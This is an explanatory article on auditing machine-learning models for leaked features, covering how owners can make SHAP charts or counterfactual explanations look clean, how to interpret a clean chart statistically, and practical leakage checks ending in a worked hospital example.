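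*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes checking the explanation instead of repairing the explainer. Its method, AXE, measures how accurately the columns an explanation ranks highest can recover the model's predictions on a dataset. If a chart ranks the debt-to-income ratio first but that ratio hardly predicts the model's scores, something is wrong with the chart. The paper reports that AXE exposed a known form of manipulation. AXE would probably do worse if the chart ranked a legitimate proxy first, because a proxy that closely follows the leaked column would recover the predictions almost as well as the leaked column itself.

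Most of this evidence comes from one known kind of manipulation. In the experiments of Carmichael and Scheirer and of Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, the hidden rule also depended on a single sensitive column, which is easy to recognize once a defense works. A leak spread over a dozen columns could stay hidden even after the defense had removed the deception, because each column would receive only a small share of the importance.

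### Choosing which explanation to report

An owner who can choose among several genuine explanations doesn't need a specially built model. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues studied this kind of selection in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (January 2026). A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the decision, such as "with €10,000 more income, you would have got the loan". The researchers call an explanation cherry-picked if the provider withheld one that ranked higher under the provider's own rule.

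In one experiment, researchers trained a random forest on census data and generated explanations with DiCE, a program that tries random changes to a row until one alters the model's prediction. A hypothetical provider avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the code, the model and the random seeds could catch this when the stated rule was to report the explanation closest to the original row. When the stated rule was to change as few columns as possible, many explanations tied, and the provider could choose among them without breaking the rule. The auditor found no discrepancies in the first ten rows and eight in the first 100. At that rate, an audit of ten random rows would miss the provider's selection about 43% of the time.

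Detection was even harder without the seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran 100 pairs of tests with different seeds. Each pair compared explanations that could change any column with explanations that had to leave the sensitive ones alone. In 25 pairs, the restricted explanations changed fewer columns on average, so the selective provider looked better than the honest one. Changing the seed often had a larger effect than the selection did, which made cherry-picked explanations statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

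This applies only partly to SHAP. A row can have many valid counterfactuals, but each column has exactly one Shapley value once the model, the row and the value function are fixed. The owner can still choose all three, and can choose which approximation to use when exact calculation takes too long.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much the approximations vary. They explained the same predictions of the same model five times, each time with 100 newly drawn background rows. For a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit loan data, two runs ranked different columns first in 42.9% of comparisons. But on German Credit and a small diabetes dataset, the column that ranked highest on average came first in about 96–97% of the explanations.

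Suppose a leak ranks first in 70% of runs for one borrower. An owner who can choose among five independent runs then has an 83% chance of finding one in which another feature ranks first. A strong leak should rarely lose first place this often, because rankings change most easily when the top features have similar values. A chart of the whole dataset also averages out some of the noise. An owner can therefore hide a leak this way most easily when the buyer sees only a few explanations of single predictions, or when the leak is weak.

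Owners can also choose among models. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, studied AutoGluon and H2O, two packages that train many models automatically, on 28 datasets. They found the column that most often ranked among the top few in models with nearly the best accuracy, then measured the share of those models in which it was not in that top group. This share was close to zero for AutoGluon on most datasets when they allowed only a small loss of accuracy, and markedly higher for H2O.

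The comparison mostly used permutation importance, not SHAP, and the packages calculated importance slightly differently. A score of zero means that one column ranks highly in every good model. A leak could be a different column that ranks highly in only some of them, so Woźnica and colleagues go too far when they interpret zero as leaving no room for manipulation. Even so, a model that makes little use of a strong leak will usually lose the accuracy that the seller wants to advertise, unless proxies carry the same information.

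### What the auditor needs to control

Selective reporting matters much less if the auditor has the model and calculates the chart independently. The auditor then has to make the choices that the owner could otherwise use to make the chart look cleaner.

The auditor should choose the rows, because an owner could leave out the few patients who have a leaked code. The background data matter just as much, as the earlier example of a background with only defaulters showed. A background can also give stable results without being representative. Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that summarizing the data by clusters made repeated runs agree better, but often put different columns at the top than the full training data did.

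An owner could lower a leaked feature's rank in the chart by splitting its column into many. Regrouping the feature's values could also lower its rank, as Hwang, Bell and colleagues showed with age. The auditor therefore needs control over the encoding, and needs the original columns as well as the versions that the model receives.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models, since realistic artificial rows depend on it. An auditor looking for leaks can also use that data to check when each value entered the database. The code shows how the team built each column, including any target encoding that turned a harmless category into a leak. With the model and code, the auditor can test a suspect column directly.

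Hinns and colleagues also recommend fixing random seeds in advance or averaging over several, and stating computing budgets as numbers of evaluations, since the number completed within a time limit depends on the hardware. They warn that reproducing a reported result shows only that the stated procedure could have produced it. The owner may have tried other procedures without reporting them.

One objection to these terms is the computing time they require. Hwang, Lee and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to explain 9,000 rows of the loan data with one configuration, and five repetitions took five times as long. At that speed, a sample of 500 rows would take about 80 minutes, but it would contain only about five cases of a code that appears in 1% of rows. Tree ensembles are much faster to explain. At the speed that Lundberg and colleagues reported, all 9,000 rows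 would take 12 minutes. But their algorithm requires access to the trees, so an owner who keeps the model secret also makes the audit slower.

The harder objection is confidentiality, since a seller may regard the model as its main asset and a hospital may be unable to hand over patient records. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial cryptographic answer. The owner first commits to a fixed set of model weights without revealing them. Each explanation then comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the recipient verify that the owner calculated it correctly from those weights without seeing them. The owner and the recipient each contribute a random number to the sampling, so the owner can't keep trying seeds until a flattering explanation appears.

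For neural networks on three standard datasets, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. That is practical for one rejected borrower, but 1,000 rows would take up to 25 hours. The system produces LIME explanations, and SHAP would need its own version. Most importantly, the proof guarantees only that the explanation came from the committed model by the agreed method. A model built to look clean would pass, because its misleading explanation is the correct output of that method.

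## How much does a clean chart prove, and which checks cover the rest?

Most clean charts come from data teams that aren't trying to hide a leak. For these teams, a clean chart lowers the probability of a leak, much as a negative medical test lowers the probability of illness. The size of the reduction depends on how common leaks are and how often the chart misses them.

### A clean chart as a negative test

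Let $\pi$ be the chance that a model has a leaked feature before anyone sees the chart. Let $s$ be the share of leaky models whose charts make the auditor suspicious, and $c$ the share of leak-free models whose charts look clean. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a leak after a clean chart is

$$P(\text{leak}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)c}$$

Nobody has measured these three numbers for SHAP audits, so the values here are assumptions. The value for $\pi$ is 40%, the share of same-stay hospital models that used diagnosis codes from that stay in the review by Ramadan and colleagues. That figure covers one kind of leak in one literature, and a team with good data records could reasonably start lower. The value for $c$ is 90%.

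Out of 1,000 models, 400 would then have a leak and 600 would not, and 540 of those 600 would have clean charts. If the audit catches 70% of leaks, 120 leaky models also have clean charts, so 18% of all clean charts come from leaky models. If it catches only 30%, 280 leaky models have clean charts, and that share rises to 34%.

| Chance of a leak beforehand | Leaks the audit catches | Chance after a clean chart | Chance after a suspicious chart |
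|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 18% | 82% |
| 40% | 30% | 34% | 67% |
| 10% | 70% | 4% | 44% |
| 10% | 30% | 8% | 25% |

Even the weaker audit is worth heeding when it flags a leak, because a flag raises the chance of a leak from 40% to 67%. A clean result lowers it only to 34%. For a clean result to lower it below 5%, the audit would have to catch about 93% of leaks.

A second check can help a lot if it doesn't miss the same leaks. If an independent check also catches 70% of leaks and passes 90% of leak-free models, the chance of a leak falls from 40% to about 7% for a model that passes both. A second SHAP chart of the same model is far from independent, because a leak spread over a dozen columns will probably have short bars in both charts.

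### When did each value become available?

The most direct check is to set the prediction time and find out, without using the model, when each column's value entered the database. A column recorded after that time fails, even if it has a short bar on the chart, many copies in the data or a sensible name.

It is hard to tell when each value became available. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored the value, because other timestamps can mislead. For example, a diagnosis marked as present on admission looks safe for a model that runs on the first day, but hospital coders add that mark after assigning the codes. Ramadan and colleagues also want papers to state the source and timing assumptions for each class of variable. Reviewers of medical prediction studies can already check timing with the PROBAST+AI checklist. According to *Artificial Intelligence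 in Predicting Postoperative Nausea and Vomiting Among Surgical Patients*, it includes a question about whether the predictors were available at the intended time of prediction.

A column can leak even when its definition looks safe. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, assembled 19 public datasets on loan default and removed the columns that a lender couldn't have known when it scored the application. The length of a loan should pass that test, since the lender and borrower agree on it at the start. But in data on US small-business loans, the default rate was 3.6% when the recorded length was a multiple of 12 months and 87.7% when it wasn't. Loans that ran to term had lengths in whole years, so the field presumably held the actual duration for loans that ended early. Only the history of the values, or an odd statistical pattern like this one, would expose the leak.

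Sometimes that history no longer exists. Upendra and colleagues recount a case from *Leakage in data mining* in which a system predicted purchases from the text of companies' websites. Some archived pages mentioned products the companies had bought after the prediction date, and filtering by date couldn't help where earlier versions of the pages were missing. A team that can't tell when a column's values were recorded should treat the column as a possible leak.

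A check of availability records also misses columns that define the outcome, such as the sensor readings in the water-quality data. To catch these, the team can write down the rule that produces the outcome and exclude every column the rule uses. Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, where they predicted which of 1,961 Mexican adults had slow gait, a weak grip or poor balance. They left all three measurements out of the inputs and reached an AUC of 0.751. Published models of frailty often reach 0.95 to 1.00, and the researchers attribute many of those scores to using the same measurements both as inputs and to define the outcome.

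### Scoring each column alone

Automated tools commonly compare every column with the outcome and flag the ones that match too closely. Alteryx's *target_leakage_data_check*, part of the Python library EvalML, does this using correlation and mutual information, with a default threshold of 0.95. The check takes seconds and needs no model, so correlated columns can't dilute each other's scores. It will find an exact copy of the outcome, whatever the column is named.

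A threshold this high misses many leaked features. If the two outcomes are equally common, a column that matches the outcome in 90% of rows has a correlation of only 0.8. With a death rate of 69% among the 1% of patients who have it and 10% among the rest, the hospital's code for dying patients has a correlation with death of only about 0.19 and an AUC of 0.53. Even if every patient with the code died, the correlation would only be about 0.29.

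*Label leakage unmasked* describes two autism screening datasets. In the first, which covers 1,054 toddlers, a questionnaire score above 3 matched the label in every case. In the second, which covers 6,075 older children and adults, everyone with the label scored at least 6, but so did 1,076 people without it. Those counts give the yes/no rule "score of at least 6" a correlation of about 0.68 with the label and an AUC of about 0.87. A cutoff of 0.95 on either measure would therefore flag the first rule but miss the second.

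Columns that are weak predictors individually can also predict the outcome very well together. Liashkov and colleagues originally dropped any column with an AUC above 0.95. On loans from Bondora, a peer-to-peer lender, that rule caught one of the 31 columns recorded too late. The other 30 together predicted default with an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.768 for the 46 legitimate columns.

One response is to score all the columns jointly. In *bioLeak*, Korkmaz (2026) compared this with a single-column scan on simulated data with four kinds of planted leak and no legitimate signal. The single-column scan caught only one of the four kinds. The joint scan flagged 74% of leaky datasets and 6% of clean ones. That 74% is close to the best possible result, since one kind of leak carried no information about the outcome in this setting. But when Korkmaz added legitimate predictors, the joint scan flagged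 every dataset, including the clean ones, because it detects any predictive signal, whether leaked or legitimate.

For rare leaks, it helps to list the outcome rate for each value of a column instead of computing one score. A death rate of 69% among patients with a code stands out against 10% for everyone else. Strict cutoffs can still miss such a leak. Liashkov and colleagues flag a value only if at least 90% of its rows are defaults and it accounts for at least half of all defaults. The hospital's code would fail both conditions of an equivalent rule for deaths. They also test whether the outcome depends on a value being missing, which would catch a field that staff leave blank only for borrowers who default.

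### Removing columns and retraining

Removing suspect columns shows how much a model's accuracy depended on them. In *bioLeak*, Korkmaz predicted three-year survival from the gene activity of 2,015 ovarian cancer samples, after adding three columns that leaked the outcome. One of them, a noisy copy of the outcome, had an AUC of about 0.77 on its own and passed the single-column scan. Removing all three lowered the model's AUC from 0.810 to 0.717.

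If accuracy falls after columns are removed, that doesn't prove they were leaks, since removing good predictors has the same effect. *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation* reports that the AUROC of models of ovarian cancer risk fell from about 1.0 to about 0.70 under a protocol meant to exclude leaks. The near-perfect score was a good reason to suspect a leak. But the protocol restricted the models to panels of biomarkers, so some of the fall may have come from losing legitimate columns.

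If accuracy doesn't fall when the suspect columns are removed, that is even weaker evidence, because an overlooked copy can supply the same information. The team can reduce this problem by also training a model on the suspect columns alone, which shows how strongly they predict the outcome. The two tests can give very different results even without a leak. Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues found that body measurements alone gave an AUC of 0.701, but adding them to age and sex raised it only from 0.734 to 0.750. A high score for the suspect columns alone can come from a leak or from a good predictor, so the team still has to check the timing.

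Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to rare leaks. If the hospital's model used only the code and the blood test, removing the code would lower the AUC from about 0.58 to 0.56, a drop that is easily mistaken for noise.

### Changing a column on real rows

A more sensitive test is to take real past cases and replace the values in the suspect columns with the values those columns will have at prediction time. This helps even when a leak is rare or its SHAP values cancel to zero. A model built to fool an explainer is also less likely to evade this test, because the test uses the rows and values that the model will receive in practice.

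The team should change all the columns that depend on the same event at once. Emptying the collection calls but leaving the late fees filled in creates an unlikely row and leaves much of the leak in place. The test can't help with a column that nobody suspects. It also shows only that the model uses a column, which isn't a problem if the column is legitimate.

### Testing on new cases

A later test set contains the same leak if the team extracts it from the same database after the outcomes are known, as with the hypertension model. To copy real use, the team has to run the model silently on new cases and save every input as it stood at the moment of prediction.

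Splitting data by date can leak information even when no column does. Liashkov and colleagues describe a benchmark that trains on loans issued before 2016 and tests on loans issued in 2016. A loan issued in December 2015 had no known outcome in January 2016, yet the training data include it. Keeping only finished loans makes this worse, because the newest loans in the training set are then mostly early defaults and early repayments. A gap between the training and test periods, as long as a loan takes to reach its outcome, fixes the problem.

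The silent run covers more failures than any other check, including leaks in columns that nobody suspected. But it is slow, and a drop in accuracy could come from a change in the patients or borrowers rather than a leak. Before outcomes arrive, the team can compare how often each column is filled in among new cases and in the training table. If a code appears in 1% of past rows and its rate hasn't changed, there is only a 5% chance that it would be missing from all of 300 new rows.

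### Planting a leak on purpose

The biggest unknown in the diagnostic calculation is the audit's detection rate, which a team can estimate for its own data. The team adds a leaked column to a copy of the table, trains the model as usual and gives the chart to a colleague who doesn't know whether there is a leak. Mixing in charts without planted leaks lets the team also estimate the false-alarm rate.

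Ten planted leaks give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the colleague finds seven, the true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 89%. With the earlier assumptions, the chance of a leak after a clean chart is between 8% and 31%. The planted leaks also have to resemble the ones the team fears. An exact copy called "outcome_2" tests very little, whereas a flag in 1% of rows, or five noisy columns with sensible names, tests the cases where charts do badly.

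Planting a leak can also test automated checks. Liashkov and colleagues run eight checks on their datasets, and they test each one on a recreation of the leak it should catch and a harmless column it should pass. They argue that "a guard that never fires is indistinguishable from a broken guard." The recreated leaks show that each check still works on the problem it was written for, but not how often it would catch new kinds of leak.

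### Why shuffled labels clear a leaked feature

In another common test, the team shuffles the outcomes among the rows, retrains the model and expects it to do no better than chance. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who don't program, recommends this when results look too good, and treats a score well above chance as a possible sign of leakage or of an error in the procedure. That advice is sound, but the team can learn almost nothing about leaked features from a score near chance.

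*Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* (Bogdan, Salim and colleagues, 2026) used the test on a model of 108 intensive-care patients, 71 of whom died. The AUC was 0.548 with shuffled outcomes, which the paper cites as support for "the absence of systematic leakage".

One column in their data recorded the highest level of breathing support each patient needed in the first 72 hours. Of the 71 patients who died, 70 had needed a ventilator, compared with 4 of the 37 survivors. For a prediction made at admission, that column is a leak. But shuffling the outcome labels assigns the 71 deaths at random, so on average about 69% of each group will have needed a ventilator, and the column no longer predicts the outcome. Even an exact copy of the outcome would pass this test, because the copy keeps the original labels and so no longer matches the shuffled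 ones.

Bogdan and colleagues did not rely on the shuffled-label test alone. The column dominated their SHAP chart, and they treated the models without it as their main results. These models had an AUC of 0.822 with admission data and 0.895 with changes over 72 hours. They also acknowledged that shuffling does not show whether columns covering a period of care reveal doctors' decisions. Here the SHAP chart was a much better guide to the leak than the shuffled labels.

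Korkmaz's ovarian cancer models are another example. The shuffled scores centered near 0.5 for all four versions, including the one with a noisy copy of the outcome. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) reports an average of 0.4993 on a depression dataset and correctly concludes that such a result "does not certify" the absence of leakage.

Shuffling the labels can expose a procedure that passes information from the test labels into training. For this to work, the team has to shuffle before any step that uses the labels and then rerun the whole pipeline. *Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline* describes 1,000 such runs, each of which selected brain regions from scratch. If a pipeline selects columns using the test labels, it will do so with the shuffled labels too, and the score will rise above chance. In *Beyond Participant-Level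 Cross-Validation*, repeating the selection step raised the average shuffled score by 0.044. Shuffling won't catch a target-encoded column that is already in the table, because its averages come from the original outcomes.

### Mistakes that leave no suspicious column

These procedural leaks are also the hardest to see in attribution charts. Sharma compared five of them on six public datasets (breast tumors, handwritten digits, wines, irises, and surveys about extramarital affairs and the 1996 US election) and two synthetic ones. The models were logistic regression, a random forest and a method that classifies each row by its five nearest neighbors. The gains below are in percentage points of AUC, and the last column describes what an auditor could expect to see.

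| Mistake | Average gain | 95% interval | Datasets with a gain | Sign in an attribution chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoding on the whole table | 2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 | 8 of 8 | A meaningless column may rank too high |
| Selecting columns on the whole table | 1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 | 7 of 8 | None, if the selected columns look plausible |
| Copying test rows into the training data | 1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 | 7 of 8 | None |
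| Scaling on the whole table | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 4 of 8 | None |
| Filling in missing values on the whole table | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 | 2 of 8 | None |

A leak's effect can differ greatly from the average, depending on the dataset and the type of model. Target encoding added 9.79 points on the affairs survey, where leak-free models had an AUC of about 0.70, and practically nothing on the wines, where their AUC was already near 1. Copied rows added 2.55 points for random forests, which can memorize individual rows, but 0.65 for logistic regression. Selecting columns on the whole table added more for logistic regression (about 2.5 points) than for forests (0.74).

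The datasets are small, and Sharma added the meaningless columns on purpose, so the figures are a poor guide to how large the effect is elsewhere. They are still good evidence that mistakes involving test labels or test rows deserve the most attention.

A team can check for such mistakes by splitting the data first, moving every later step inside the training portion and seeing whether the score falls. *Urinary extracellular vesicle microRNA profiles and prostate cancer biopsy outcome* describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers deliberately selected 50 columns using all the outcomes and compared the result with a clean run on the same splits. To find copied rows, a team needs to search separately for near-identical cases. Korkmaz found 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples split between training and test data, even when each test set was an entire study.

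### Matching the checks to the failures

| Why the chart misses the leak | Checks that cover it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Several columns share the credit | Availability records; training on the group alone; changing the whole group | A copy that nobody put in the group |
| The leak affects only a few rows | Outcome rate for each value; changing the column on those rows | Values too rare for a reliable rate |
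| Impossible rows or cancellation distort the SHAP values | Changing columns on real rows | A column that nobody suspects |
| The column has a sensible name | Availability records; planted leaks with sensible names | Values that someone later overwrote |
| The column helps to define the outcome | Written outcome rule; single-column scores | A rule that nobody documented |
| The owner built the model to look clean | Silent run; changing columns on the auditor's own rows | A leak too weak to affect the results noticeably |
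| The leak isn't in any column | Splitting first; shuffled labels; search for duplicates | Subtler links between training and test cases |

### One audit from start to finish

Return to the hospital model with a code that staff enter only for dying patients. Suppose the hospital has 20,000 past admissions and wants a prediction 24 hours after each patient arrives. The code appears in 200 of the rows, and 138 of those patients died. The SHAP chart shows the blood test well above the code, and nothing near the top looks wrong. (These numbers are invented, apart from those that follow from the earlier example.)

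The team first checks when the system stored each value. The blood test enters the database within a few hours, so it passes. The code carries the date of admission, but the system stored it after discharge, so it fails. The ward column holds only the patient's latest ward. Nobody can tell what it showed at 24 hours, so the team marks it as suspect.

The team next checks the single-column scores. The code's correlation of 0.19 is far below EvalML's threshold, but the list of outcome rates shows 69% for patients with the code. The rate is almost the same for patients whose latest ward is the palliative unit, and the two sets of patients are nearly the same 200 people. The team therefore treats the two columns as a group.

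The team changes the code and the ward on those 200 rows to find out whether the model uses them. Suppose training has divided the code's original weight of 3 equally between the two. For a typical patient, removing the code alone lowers the predicted risk from 69% to 33%, and changing the ward as well lowers it to 10%. Testing only the code would therefore underestimate the leak.

The team then removes both columns and retrains. The overall AUC hardly changes, but the model now predicts about 21 deaths among the 200 patients instead of 138. This makes the model less accurate on past data, but the hospital would never have had that extra accuracy at 24 hours. If another table records the ward at admission, the team can add it back.

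The new SHAP chart also looks clean. Before relying on it, the team plants ten rare or divided leaks in copies of the table and mixes the resulting charts with ten charts made without a planted leak. A colleague spots three of the ten leaks and raises one false alarm. Those are the rates in the weaker case above, so a clean chart alone would lower a 40% chance of a leak only to 34%. The earlier checks have presumably lowered the starting chance already, but the chart adds little to them.

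Finally, the hospital runs the model silently on new patients and saves its inputs at 24 hours. After 300 patients, the team finds that a field for discharge plans, filled in for 4% of past patients, has been empty every time. If the field were still filled in at that rate, the chance of this would be about 1 in 200,000, so the team removes the field and retrains again. Judging accuracy takes longer, because only about 32 of the 300 patients will die, and with so few deaths, an AUC of around 0.8 would be uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction.
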